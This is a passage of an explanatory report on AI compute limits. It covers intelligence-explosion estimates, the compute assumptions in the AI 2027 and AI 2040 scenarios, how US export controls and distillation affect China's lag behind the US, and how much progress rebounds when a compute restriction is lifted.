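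According to Epoch AI, existing models of a software intelligence explosion don't count growth in training compute as a source of software progress, so they attribute too much of that progress to research and overstate $r$. Multiplying Tadepalli's efficiency returns of 1.07 by the ratio of Forethought's doubling times, 7 to 13, gives about 0.6, well below the threshold for acceleration. Davidson and Houlden already made a correction of almost the same size when they reduced $r$ from 3 to 1.7 to account for the loss of larger machines, so their final figure of 1.2 shouldn't fall again for this reason.

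Scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Forethought points out that larger computers may bring new useful algorithms within reach. If so, past progress is a poor guide to what AI researchers would find if compute were frozen at a much higher level. Better training data is another way around the limit. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could find many improvements to training data just by trying different data and measuring the results.

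All of these measurements cover pre-training, but many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning also depends on scale, because a small model succeeds too rarely to learn much. However, nobody has published a measurement of how the gains from reinforcement learning vary with compute.

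## How do AI 2027 and AI 2040 represent compute limits?

AI 2027 and AI 2040 are scenario forecasts from the AI Futures Project. Each tells a story about one possible future, with dated events, and is backed by separate estimates of things like chip supply. The authors decide what governments and companies do, and use the estimates to keep the story plausible. They don't run the same future with and without a compute limit, so neither forecast is a simulation of a policy.

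Neither scenario tests a cap on the world's compute. In AI 2027 (April 2025), China has too few chips and steals an American model. In AI 2040 (July 2026), governments delay superintelligence by ten years by holding back algorithms instead of chips, so the world's compute still grows by a factor of thousands. The best-supported numbers are AI 2027's estimates of chip supply. The estimates of delay have much weaker evidence, and some are readers' guesses.

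### AI 2027's chip forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), AI 2027's compute supplement, projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Better chips contribute 1.35x a year and higher production 1.65x. The main bottlenecks are fast memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors. Dean expects suppliers to double capacity in both each year, then lowers the growth figure because the products are getting harder to make.

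| Year | World stock at year end (H100e) | Made that year (H100e) | AI data center spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 5 million | \$270 billion |
| 2025 | 18 million | 11 million | \$400 billion |
| 2026 | 40 million | 25 million | \$600 billion |
| 2027 | 100 million | 60 million | \$1 trillion |

This forecast has held up well so far. Dean had forecast 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Stanford HAI counted 17.1 million. Spending may be running ahead of the forecast, since four American companies alone are spending about \$550 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a later scenario, draws heavily on Dean's work, so agreement between the two isn't independent evidence.

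Dean also projects that the leading developer's share of world compute will rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% at the end of 2027, so its own compute will grow 3.4x a year. In the same projection, the combined share of five American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta) rises from about 20% to about 65%. For Google and Meta, this counts only the chips they use to develop advanced AI.

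China's share of world compute stays at about 13%. Dean assumes that the US enforces its export controls poorly, that smuggling continues, and that Chinese factories make large numbers of chips about three years behind Nvidia's in quality. The main change is that China devotes 90% of its chips to developing advanced AI by the end of 2027, up from 20% or 40% in 2024 (Dean gives both figures). Its development effort therefore grows from 2% or 3% of world compute to 12%. Export controls that held China's total share constant would do little to restrain this effort until China had no more chips to move from other work.

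### What the chips do in the AI 2027 story

In AI 2027, China pools its chips in one national project that holds about 10% of world compute. The project still falls behind the leading American developer, a fictional company called OpenBrain, and China steals OpenBrain's model Agent-2. Dean estimates that training Agent-2 takes $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP over about eleven months. The theft gives China the model without using any of its own chips to train it, which a forecast based only on the two countries' chip stocks would not account for.

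The story then splits into two endings, a race and a slowdown. In the slowdown ending, the US consolidates compute from other American companies under OpenBrain. Based on Dean's compute shares, OpenBrain could end up with as much as 65% of world compute, about three times what it had before and five times what China's project has. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, AI Futures Project now estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, tripling OpenBrain's compute would roughly double the speed of its intelligence explosion. In the story, though, OpenBrain uses its larger lead to go slower and build safer models. The endings also differ in how carefully OpenBrain treats its AI, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the consolidation.

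Dean's estimates of how OpenBrain uses its chips suggest that a cap on the size of new training runs would change little in 2027, while a limit on experiment compute would restrict the fastest-growing use. Research experiments grow from 4% of OpenBrain's compute in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, or from 10,000 H100e to over 5 million. The share for training runs falls from 40% to 20%, and in 2027 OpenBrain mostly continues to train the large model it built in 2026. Only about 6% of the chips run AI researchers, because Dean expects OpenBrain to have plenty of research labour and too little compute for its experiments.

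The timing of the takeoff doesn't reflect this shortage. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long AI takes to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, assuming training compute doesn't increase. Its estimates therefore already describe a halt in training compute growth, and the scenario still gets from one to the other between March and December 2027. Since the original timeline model also left out experiment compute, the supplements provide very little basis for estimating how much later superintelligence would arrive if OpenBrain had half as many chips.

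Dean describes the forecast's figures for chip production and distribution as "relatively informed" and mostly independent of the story, whereas the figures for how OpenBrain uses its compute are speculative and depend heavily on the rapid progress in the plot. The distribution figures still depend partly on the story, since the leading developer's share assumes that its revenue reaches a rate of \$50 billion a year by the end of 2026. The authors chose the pooling of Chinese chips, the theft and the American consolidation as plot events rather than deriving them from a model.

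### Why AI 2040 adds chips and holds back algorithms

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a policy the group presents as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that it assumes the American government makes only good choices, while other countries follow their own interests. According to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the scenario, the authors put the chance that governments carry out Plan A at 3% to 15%.

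The two countries begin in 2029 by declaring where their chips are and pausing all new training runs, though developers can keep running existing models. Research restarts in 2030 under shared rules. Developers must publish almost all of their research, and a rising ceiling limits how capable AI may become. In 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, the governments stop raising the ceiling so that researchers can work on making AI trustworthy.

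In a supplement that Forethought quotes, the stock of chips grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (5x) a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. Forethought calculates that compute is about 100 times larger by 2033 and about 10,000 times larger by 2040. Hamamoto reports a world stock of 60 billion H100e in 2034. That fits the growth rates reasonably well, since three years at 5x would turn the 200 million H100e of early 2029 into 25 billion.

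Compute thus grows more than twice as fast under Plan A's slowdown as it does in AI 2027's race. Dean's supplement projected that chip output would grow more slowly after 2027, by roughly 1.7x a year, as factories ran short of capacity. AI 2040's faster growth comes from its own economic model, in which robots expand industry so quickly that GDP grows by about 50% in 2032. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute seriously doubts such growth is realistic. When a reader raised shortages of power, memory and factory capacity, AI Futures Project answered that these bottlenecks are real but not tight enough to prevent the growth in the scenario.

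The authors have also revised AI 2040 since July, and its website lists corrections and updates up to 23 September 2026. One revised figure is the annual dividend that American adults receive, which Astral Codex Ten describes as tied to compute. In the launch version it reached \$1.6 million in 2035, and in the version Hamamoto checked in October it is about \$1 million. It therefore helps to note the version when quoting AI 2040's economic figures.

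The authors would rather AI progress came from more chips than from better algorithms, because governments can switch off or destroy a data center but can't recall an algorithm after it leaks. Hidden projects can also copy a published idea, but not a data center. Forethought acknowledges that more compute has another advantage, since it lets developers use large models whose written reasoning people can follow, instead of smaller ones that reason in a form people can't read.

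In terms of $E = C \times S$, Plan A lets $C$ grow and tries to restrain $S$ with rules on algorithms. Restraining $S$ gets harder as $C$ grows, because developers can also use the extra chips for experiments that improve algorithms. If they used a constant share of their chips for experiments, a 10,000-fold increase in compute would raise research effort about 39-fold, at the AI Futures Model's rate of 2.5 times for each tenfold increase.

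AI Futures Project expects compulsory publication to help slow algorithmic progress, since a company gains less from an algorithm that its rivals can read. But according to one commenter, Romeo Dean has since agreed that most of the slowdown must come from regulators rather than publication. Another commenter doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. In the round numbers from the start, software contributes 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and compute 0.6. If the software part is halved while compute grows at Plan A's 0.7, the total is 0.9 a year, almost as fast as the 1.0 without restrictions. In that case, nearly all of the delay would have to come from the ceiling on capabilities.

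Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimates that going from an Automated Coder to AI capable of taking over would take about six years under Plan A, instead of about one. The supplement containing these estimates calls them "rough best guesses", as quoted by Hamamoto.

The scenario's two main dates have little modelling behind them. Hamamoto explains that 2030 comes from the lead author, Thomas Larsen, who saw roughly even odds when work on the scenario began that AI research would be fully automated by then. If the group's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is right, a deal in 2029 would come too late for events to follow the story. As for 2040, Alexander writes that it is "just for narrative flow" that superintelligence comes soon after humans hand control to trusted AI, and that waiting until 2100 would be fine if the AI asked for it.

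Forethought reports that under the plan, China's share of world compute rises from 8% before the deal to 20% in 2040, while the US share falls from 80% to 35% and other countries' share rises from 12% to 45%. China's compute therefore grows from a tenth of America's to more than half. AI 2027 instead kept China's share roughly constant.

### A hidden project with 500,000 H100e

In one branch of AI 2040, a secret project keeps working on superintelligence with about 500,000 H100e. It would need more than ten years to make the progress that takes about one year in the race scenario. When a reader asked why, AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the project has very little of it. By comparison, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and roughly half of that goes to AI R&D.

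The group built a separate model of hidden projects, but a simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose the leading developer still has 15% to 20% of world compute in 2029, as in Dean's forecast, and uses half of it for R&D. That gives it 15 to 20 million H100e for R&D, or 30 to 40 times as much as the hidden project. If each tenfold difference in compute makes progress five times slower, the hidden project is 11 to 13 times slower and needs more than a decade to match one year of the leading developer's progress.

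The result depends heavily on the project's size. Alexander reports that the group expects governments to find 98.5% of existing chips, and that even a country using the undiscovered 1.5% would need "north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. But 1.5% of 200 million H100e is 3 million, and by the same simple calculation, a single project with all of those chips would make one year of normal progress in only three or four years. The group's longer estimate must therefore also depend on other assumptions, perhaps about how much useful software reaches the project or how far it is from superintelligence when the deal begins.

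Leaks could speed the project up, and the group says preventing them is one of its main reasons for slowing algorithmic progress. Chip failures would slow the project down. At *GATE*'s wear rate of 30% a year, 500,000 H100e would shrink to about 84,000 in five years if the project couldn't buy replacements.

The group's estimate also implies a limit on how long Plan A can safely last. Alexander argues that if the deal lasts too long, it may collapse as arms control treaties have, a hidden project may catch up, or chips and algorithms may improve until a small cluster can train dangerous AI. The group therefore wants to finish the safety research within a decade or two.

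### Alternatives that restrict the chips

The most direct compute limits appear in Plan S, the scenario's sketch of a global shutdown, and in readers' proposals.

| Proposal | What happens to chips | What happens to algorithms | Predicted effect | Support for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan S | Existing chips keep running finished models but do no large training runs | Governments ban research on better ones | Progress at least ten times slower while the deal holds | The authors' judgement, written into the story |
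| Plan S plus dismantling the supply chain | Governments destroy chip factories and many existing chips | Less need for control | 10 to 20 years to rebuild and train leading AI again | A commenter's guess |
| Restricting compute alone | Governments heavily restrict supply | Research continues | 15 to 30 years of delay "in many worlds" | A commenter's guess |

Hamamoto reports that the authors think Plan S might be better than Plan A, partly because it is simpler and harder for inexpert regulators to botch. They still prefer Plan A because they expect a shutdown deal to collapse, plausibly within a decade or so. Until then, safety researchers would have weaker AI systems to study, so the race would restart with less safety progress.

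Dismantling the chip supply chain is meant to answer this objection. If the deal collapsed, no country could race at full speed until it had rebuilt its factories. The commenter who proposed this would also destroy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits and the equipment used to make them, and would disperse the teams that build them. Another commenter cites press reports that China has worked on such a machine since about 2019, finished a prototype in 2025 and hopes to make working chips with it by 2028. That would be nine years for one machine, while the rest of the world's supply chain still existed, which suggests that 10 to 20 years is a reasonable guess for rebuilding. But no one in the discussion had seen a detailed study, and AI Futures Project asked for one.

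In the models, dismantling would stop compute growth and slowly reduce the existing stock. Without new chips, a stock that loses 30% a year shrinks to a tenth of its size in about six and a half years, so progress would keep slowing for as long as the deal lasted.

The authors consider this plan "plausibly as good or better than Plan A" but worry more about hidden projects under it. A secret stock of 100,000 chips gives little advantage in a world with billions of chips, but much more in one with hardly any. Over ten years, a secret project might also improve its algorithms by one or two orders of magnitude. The commenter replied that neither the US nor China would be likely to start one if both feared AI enough to destroy their own factories. A secret project would also have no large stock of robots and data centers to take over. AI Futures Project has a model for comparing such cases, but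 one author doesn't think the answer is obvious.

The estimate of 15 to 30 years for restricting compute alone came without a calculation, but the AI Futures Model's runs that stop compute growth give some idea of what such a delay would require. Stopping growth in 2027 delayed superintelligence by at least 13 years, while stopping it in 2029 delayed it by less than four. Also cutting compute tenfold could make a late stop much more effective. A delay of 15 to 30 years is therefore plausible if governments act early or take away most of the chips that developers already have, but it is too optimistic for a freeze that begins shortly before AI automates its own research.

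Another commenter objects that limiting large clusters, however strictly, won't be enough while researchers can share ideas freely, because someone may find an algorithm that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. Such an algorithm would be a bigger problem for restricting compute alone than for Plan A or Plan S, which also slow algorithmic progress. The commenter wants penalties for spreading new AI research. The authors are open to stricter rules if there is political will for them, but they warn that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

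Forethought also leans toward restricting chips first and letting software advance slowly, though it isn't sure this is safer. Governments that start with few chips can add more later if smaller models turn out to be hard to trust. Reversing a chip buildup would mean destroying hugely valuable data centers and factories, and until that happened, the extra compute could make any later race much faster. Forethought accepts that better software is more likely than hardware to reach hidden projects. It suggests favoring algorithms that work only at large scale, so that a project with few chips would gain little from copying them.

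## How many months behind does a compute deficit put a country?

Export controls aim to leave one country with less compute than another, and forecasters usually express the result as a lag in months. A country with a fifth of its rival's compute would be about 14 months behind if progress came only from compute. It would be about 8 months behind if it also got every algorithmic improvement at the same time as its rival.

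In late 2026, the US has roughly 15 times as much AI compute as China, measured by processing power, which by the same calculation implies a lag of 14 months to two years. Yet most measurements put Chinese models only four to eight months behind. Chinese developers have stayed close partly by renting American chips abroad, using American algorithms and training on the answers of American models.

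### From a ratio to a lag

Suppose the leading country has $k$ times as much compute as the follower, and compute in both countries grows by a factor of $G$ each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after $t$ years, when $G^t = k$, so

$$\text{lag} = \frac{\log k}{\log G}$$

For a fivefold deficit and growth of 4x a year, this gives a lag of about 14 months. The growth rate is realistic, since McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that frontier training compute has grown 4.2x a year since 2018. If the relevant measure is effective compute, and it grows 10x a year, the lag is about 8 months. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the deficit, it grows much more slowly than the deficit does. At 10x a year, the lag from a fiftyfold deficit is only 12 months longer than the lag from a fivefold one.

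The 8-month figure is for two countries with equally good algorithms. A follower that had to discover its own algorithms would fall behind in software too. At the AI Futures Model's rate, having a fifth of the leader's experiment compute would divide its research effort by about 1.9. With $\beta$ between 0.65 and 1 in the research law, the leader's software would settle at 1.9 to 2.7 times the efficiency of the follower's. The follower's combined deficit in compute and software would then be a factor of 9 to 13, which would put it 12 to 14 months behind.

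The ratio also has to stay constant. If the leader's compute grew 4x a year and the follower's only 3x, the lag would lengthen by 2.5 months every year, counting compute alone.

The same compute deficit puts a country more months behind when growth is slower. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that growth in the world's AI compute has already slowed from 3.4x a year to about 2.2x, and projects that it will slow to 1.25x by 2031. If training compute also grew 2.2x a year and software grew 2.5x, a country with a fivefold compute deficit would be 11 months behind. If training compute grew only 1.25x a year, with the same software growth, the country would be 17 months behind.

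### The same lag can hide a growing gap

How much better the leader's AI is depends on how fast AI is improving as well as on the lag in months. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem before answering. The rate for models without reasoning is 6 points a year. A seven-month lag is a gap of 3.5 points at the slower rate and about 8 points at the faster one.

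Progress in 2026 may have been faster still. Epoch AI finds that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and by 8 points. Gaining 8 points in four months suggests that the frontier is rising by about 24 points a year, though this is only a rough estimate because the best score rises in jumps. Four months of progress in 2026 seems to equal about seven months at the earlier rate.

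During a takeoff, the same lag in months could mean a much larger gap in capability. If AI progressed ten times faster in both countries, a follower seven months behind would be missing almost six years of progress at today's speed. With a constant compute ratio, the lag would shrink, because the follower would also progress faster. But if the leader automates its research first, its software lead could grow before the follower's research speeds up.

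### How much compute each country has

According to Europe 2031, which uses Epoch AI's database of chip owners, China has about 5% of the world's AI compute measured in H100 equivalents, less than half of the 13% that AI 2027 assumed. China's share by power consumption is higher, at 11.5%, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. The 5% figure is therefore the better guide to lag.

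The American share is less certain. Europe 2031 forecasts slightly under 70% for 2031, and AI 2040's scenario starts at 80%, before its deal. Neither figure is a count of today's chips, but a share of 70% to 80% would give the US 14 to 16 times China's processing power.

China is even further behind in making chips. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire compared the production plans of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, with Nvidia's. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips as the high end of public estimates, their total processing power would fall from 5% of that of Nvidia's chips in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, but it also leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips.

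Older counts suggest a smaller deficit. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that the US would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. That comparison counts weak and strong chips equally.

| Measure of the deficit | US advantage | Lag if effective compute grows 10x a year | Lag if only compute counts, at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
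| Number of chips, end of 2025 | 3x | 6 months | 10 months |
| Power consumption | 6x to 7x | 9 to 10 months | 16 to 17 months |
| Processing power | 14x to 16x | 14 months | 23 to 24 months |
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | 25x | 17 months | 28 months |
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2027 | 50x | 20 months | 34 months |

The rows for chip output show the lag China would approach if it could use only Huawei's chips and the US only Nvidia's. The gap between the two countries' existing chip stocks is proportionally smaller than the gap in output, because China's stock includes many imported chips.

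National totals also matter less than how many chips each country's best developer can use. CSIS argues that China only has to gather enough compute for one laboratory to match the American leaders. China's 5% share of the world's 17.1 million H100e at the end of 2025 would be about 0.9 million, roughly half of what OpenAI has. A Chinese project with half of those chips would have a quarter of OpenAI's compute and be seven months behind. With a fifth of them, it would be a year behind. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) described Chinese compute as fragmented between dozens of developers. This makes the one-year lag more realistic unless the government pools the chips.

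### How export controls change the ratio

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The US and its allies also restrict the machines and high-bandwidth memory that China needs to make its own chips, and TSMC is not allowed to make advanced AI chips for Chinese companies. A ban on chip sales lowers China's compute directly, while limits on machines and memory slow the growth of its domestic supply. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of the chips made by SMIC, China's main manufacturer, work properly, compared with 90% of TSMC's. In 2024 Huawei made about 200,000 AI chips, while Nvidia legally delivered around a million weakened chips to China.

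Looser controls could therefore shorten the lag quickly. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China the Nvidia H200, and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). McGuire calculated that three million H200s would be about 9% of Nvidia's 2026 output, and would provide more computing power than China could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029. Added to Huawei's 4%, they would reduce the American advantage in new chips from 25-fold to sevenfold. If the same ratios applied to total compute, the lag would fall from 17 months to 10.

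### The measured lag

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the US, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In August 2026, AI Futures Project estimated the American lead at about four to eight months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It judged the model about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks in advance and included some with unpublished questions, which developers can't train for. V4 Pro came close to the best American model in mathematics, but solved only 46% of a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5.

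After Moonshot, a Beijing developer, released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead may have collapsed. Kimi K3 had beaten Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a general ranking of chatbots. But a joint government evaluation, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that it trailed the best American models at hacking. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In 41 other hacking tasks, it never took full control of the target program, while the best American models did so in about 20. The evaluation covers only hacking and doesn't convert the gap into months, but The Decoder reports that UK AISI had earlier put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six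 to ten at the start of 2025.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) attributes its June figure to Bloomberg Intelligence, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gives about 3% in October. Converting any of these figures into months requires knowing how fast the score rises. On a test that the best models have nearly mastered, many months of progress may add only a point or two.

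These comparisons cover only models that people outside the developer can test. If American developers keep stronger models to themselves for longer than Chinese developers do, the true lag is longer than the measured one.

### The lag is shorter than the formula predicts

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and that GPT-5 took about $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, though it labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative. The 16-fold difference implies a lag of 14 months if effective compute grows 10x a year. But OpenAI's o3 had passed Kimi's score in April 2025, only seven months before Kimi's release.

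Concentration can't explain this difference, because the comparison is already between single training runs. If effective compute grows 10x a year, a seven-month lag means a 3.8x deficit in effective compute. If the estimates are right, Moonshot must therefore have got about four times as much out of each operation as it would have with equal algorithms.

Some of that gain may come from Moonshot's own engineering, and some probably comes from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. This transfers part of what the stronger model learned without repeating all the computation behind it. While distillation works, the lag depends less on the ratio of chips and more on how quickly the follower can collect answers and train on them. It is much less useful for overtaking the leader, because a follower that has caught up has no better model to copy.

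Distilled models may also be weaker than their benchmark scores indicate. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on the hacking tests. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that a tighter limit on compute would weaken distillation too, because developers need a minimum amount of compute to do it well.

Researchers also publish some algorithms, and spies can steal others. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government, so China could obtain superhuman AI soon after the US develops it. Stealing a finished model, as in AI 2027, would cut the lag to almost nothing.

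Counts of chips by owner also miss those that Chinese companies rent. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in Southeast Asian data centers, on chips that the US wouldn't allow them to import. If Chinese developers rented as much compute abroad as China owns, their deficit would halve and the predicted lag would shorten by almost four months. Smuggling adds to China's compute as well. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting \$2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

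Controls also take time to work, because companies keep the chips they already have. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences to buy advanced chips. By then, as McGuire told investingLive (2026), subsidiaries had very likely bought large numbers of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the guidance didn't require data centers to switch them off.

Even a total ban on new supplies would work gradually. Suppose China's stock of compute stopped growing while America's kept growing 2.2x a year. After one year, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would be 2.2 times larger, which would add four months to China's lag if effective compute grows 10x a year. If 30% of China's chips also wore out that year, as *GATE* assumes, the lag would grow by six months.

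### If American help stopped

AI Futures Project estimates that if the US halted its own AI development, China would take about a year to catch up, although it is four to eight months behind now. China would progress more slowly because it would no longer have new American models to distill or new American algorithms to use. Four to eight months of progress in a year is a third to two thirds of the normal pace.

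The one-year estimate may be too low if China had to rely on its own compute. In the AI Futures Model, a developer with a tenth of the compute takes about six times as long to make the same progress. If its compute also stopped growing, a six-month gap would become three years or more. The one-year estimate fits this result better if China's compute keeps growing quickly, or if its developers can still learn more from existing American work.

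The group uses the estimate to argue that the US could slow down on its own for a limited time. An American slowdown would slow China as well, and the US could speed up again if China got too close. By this reasoning, the US could gain at most a year or so of extra time by acting alone, but several years or even decades through an international agreement.

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the US blocks chip smuggling, closes off overseas data centers and prevents distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the loopholes stay open or the government loosens its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

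The paper cites an estimate that, with tighter US restrictions, the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry. The formula converts that ratio to a lag of 12 to 21 months, close to Anthropic's range. But the formula predicts a lag that long only if Chinese developers can't make up for missing chips in other ways, which is why the scenario also requires an end to distillation.

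Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies because they would weaken its Chinese competitors and protect its own models from copying. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of unfounded confidence and of ignoring contrary evidence. The measured lags don't settle the argument, since researchers made most of the measurements while both loopholes were open.

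### A test since November 2026

The US began to close the overseas route on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. It also requires licences to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing limits on chip shipments.

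Moonshot depends heavily on foreign providers. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, may be delayed until mid-2027.

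If each release still brought the same improvement, doubling the time between releases would halve Moonshot's pace. It would lose another six months for every year that the restriction lasted, so a developer seven months behind now would be 13 months behind after one year and 19 after two. The lag would be within Anthropic's range by late 2027. The loss could be smaller, because each release might bring a bigger improvement after a longer wait. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) forecasts a smaller lag of up to nine months.

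Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November but missed that date. One of The Business Times' sources blames part of the delay on better American safeguards against distillation, and says the chip rule could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI has released a model with 750 billion parameters and says its new design lets it match models three to four times larger. If that is true, better algorithms are already making up for some of the missing compute.

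The rule may also add to American compute. Asian data centers have begun to look for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7% between the end of October and late November. If American developers rent the chips that Chinese developers lose, the ratio of American to Chinese compute will rise by more than the Chinese loss alone would cause.

Even so, a longer lag in 2027 wouldn't show how much the chips alone matter. Chinese companies are losing rented compute and distillation at the same time because the US government and American developers are both cracking down, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*.

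## Does progress rebound when a limit is lifted?

Governments can loosen limits on compute as suddenly as they impose them. In January 2026, the US eased its rules on selling H200 chips to China, and a treaty could collapse in a day.

After a limit is lifted, the speed of AI progress would depend mainly on whether chips had built up while it was in force. By a simple calculation, a developer that got back the chips it lost in a tenfold cut would briefly progress at 1.67 times normal speed and recover about three months of the lost time. If its chip stock had also grown tenfold while the law kept it from using most of the chips for research, it would briefly progress at about 17 times normal speed.

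### What builds up under each kind of limit

A compute overhang is compute or software that builds up unused during a restriction and that developers can quickly use once the restriction ends. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman measures it as the number of orders of magnitude by which leading developers could quickly scale up training compute if the law allowed it.

An overhang can consist of chips that developers own but are not allowed to use for training, factories that could soon make more chips, or algorithms that researchers found during the restriction. The form of the limit determines which of these accumulate.

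| Limit | Chips | Chip factories | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of training runs | Pile up, because developers still buy them to serve users | Expand | Improves through smaller experiments |
| Cap on R&D's share of compute | Pile up outside R&D | Expand | Improves more slowly |
| Ban on making AI chips | Dwindle as old ones fail | Remain, but make no AI chips | Improves more slowly |
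| Removal of both chips and factories | Mostly disappear | Disappear | Improves much more slowly |
| Limits on algorithms alone, as in AI 2040's Plan A | Pile up | Expand | Banned algorithms pile up unused |

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview about AI 2040, Kokotajlo explains why barred chips are more dangerous than unbuilt ones. When a ban on building data centers ends, developers still have to build them, which can take years, whereas developers with barred chips only have to change what the chips are doing.

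Compute would recover faster after a production halt if the chip factories were still in working order. In Dean's forecast, chips made in 2026 make up more than half of the world's stock at the end of that year, so a halt that left the factories intact might lose much of its effect within a year or two of ending. Removing the factories along with the chips, as *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes, would leave almost no hardware overhang.

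Stein-Perlman argues that raising the cost of compute or slowing the spread of ideas clearly doesn't create an overhang. To avoid an overhang from caps on training, he suggests raising the cap gradually instead of ending it on a fixed date.

### How large would the jump be?

The flow equation, in which effective compute grows at the rate $TS/E$, gives a rough answer. After a tenfold cut, progress settles at a sixth of normal speed, meaning the speed of a developer with full compute at the same capability. The cut divides the rate of training, $T$, by ten but progress by only six, so better software, $S$, must make up the difference:

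$$\frac{S_{\text{cut}}}{S_{\text{full}}} = \frac{10}{6} \approx 1.67$$

If the developer then gets its chips back, $T$ rises tenfold while $S$ and $E$ are still the same. Progress jumps from a sixth of normal speed to 1.67 times normal. It then slows again over the following months, as new training runs use the better software.

The rebound is small compared with the delay. If software efficiency normally grows tenfold a year, an unrestricted developer would improve it by a factor of 1.67 in less than three months, so the rebound can't recover much more time than that. A six-year cut would set developers back by five years of normal progress, and restoring the chips would recover about three months of it. After a much shorter cut, the rebound would be smaller because software would have had less time to pull ahead.

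This result changes if the developer can stockpile compute while the limit is in force. Suppose the government lets the developer use only a tenth of its original compute for R&D but allows its total stock to grow tenfold, which takes just under six years at 1.5x a year. Lifting the limit then gives the developer a hundred times as much compute for R&D, and progress jumps to 16.7 times normal speed. At that rate, effective compute doubles in about a week.

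The jump would shrink by half within about two weeks, but progress would stay faster than normal because the developer would now have ten times its original compute. By the same estimate, that makes progress about six times faster for as long as the chips last. The equation treats training as continuous, but developers would need time to prepare a run a hundred times larger, so the real jump would be less sudden.

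### When extra spending makes takeoff faster

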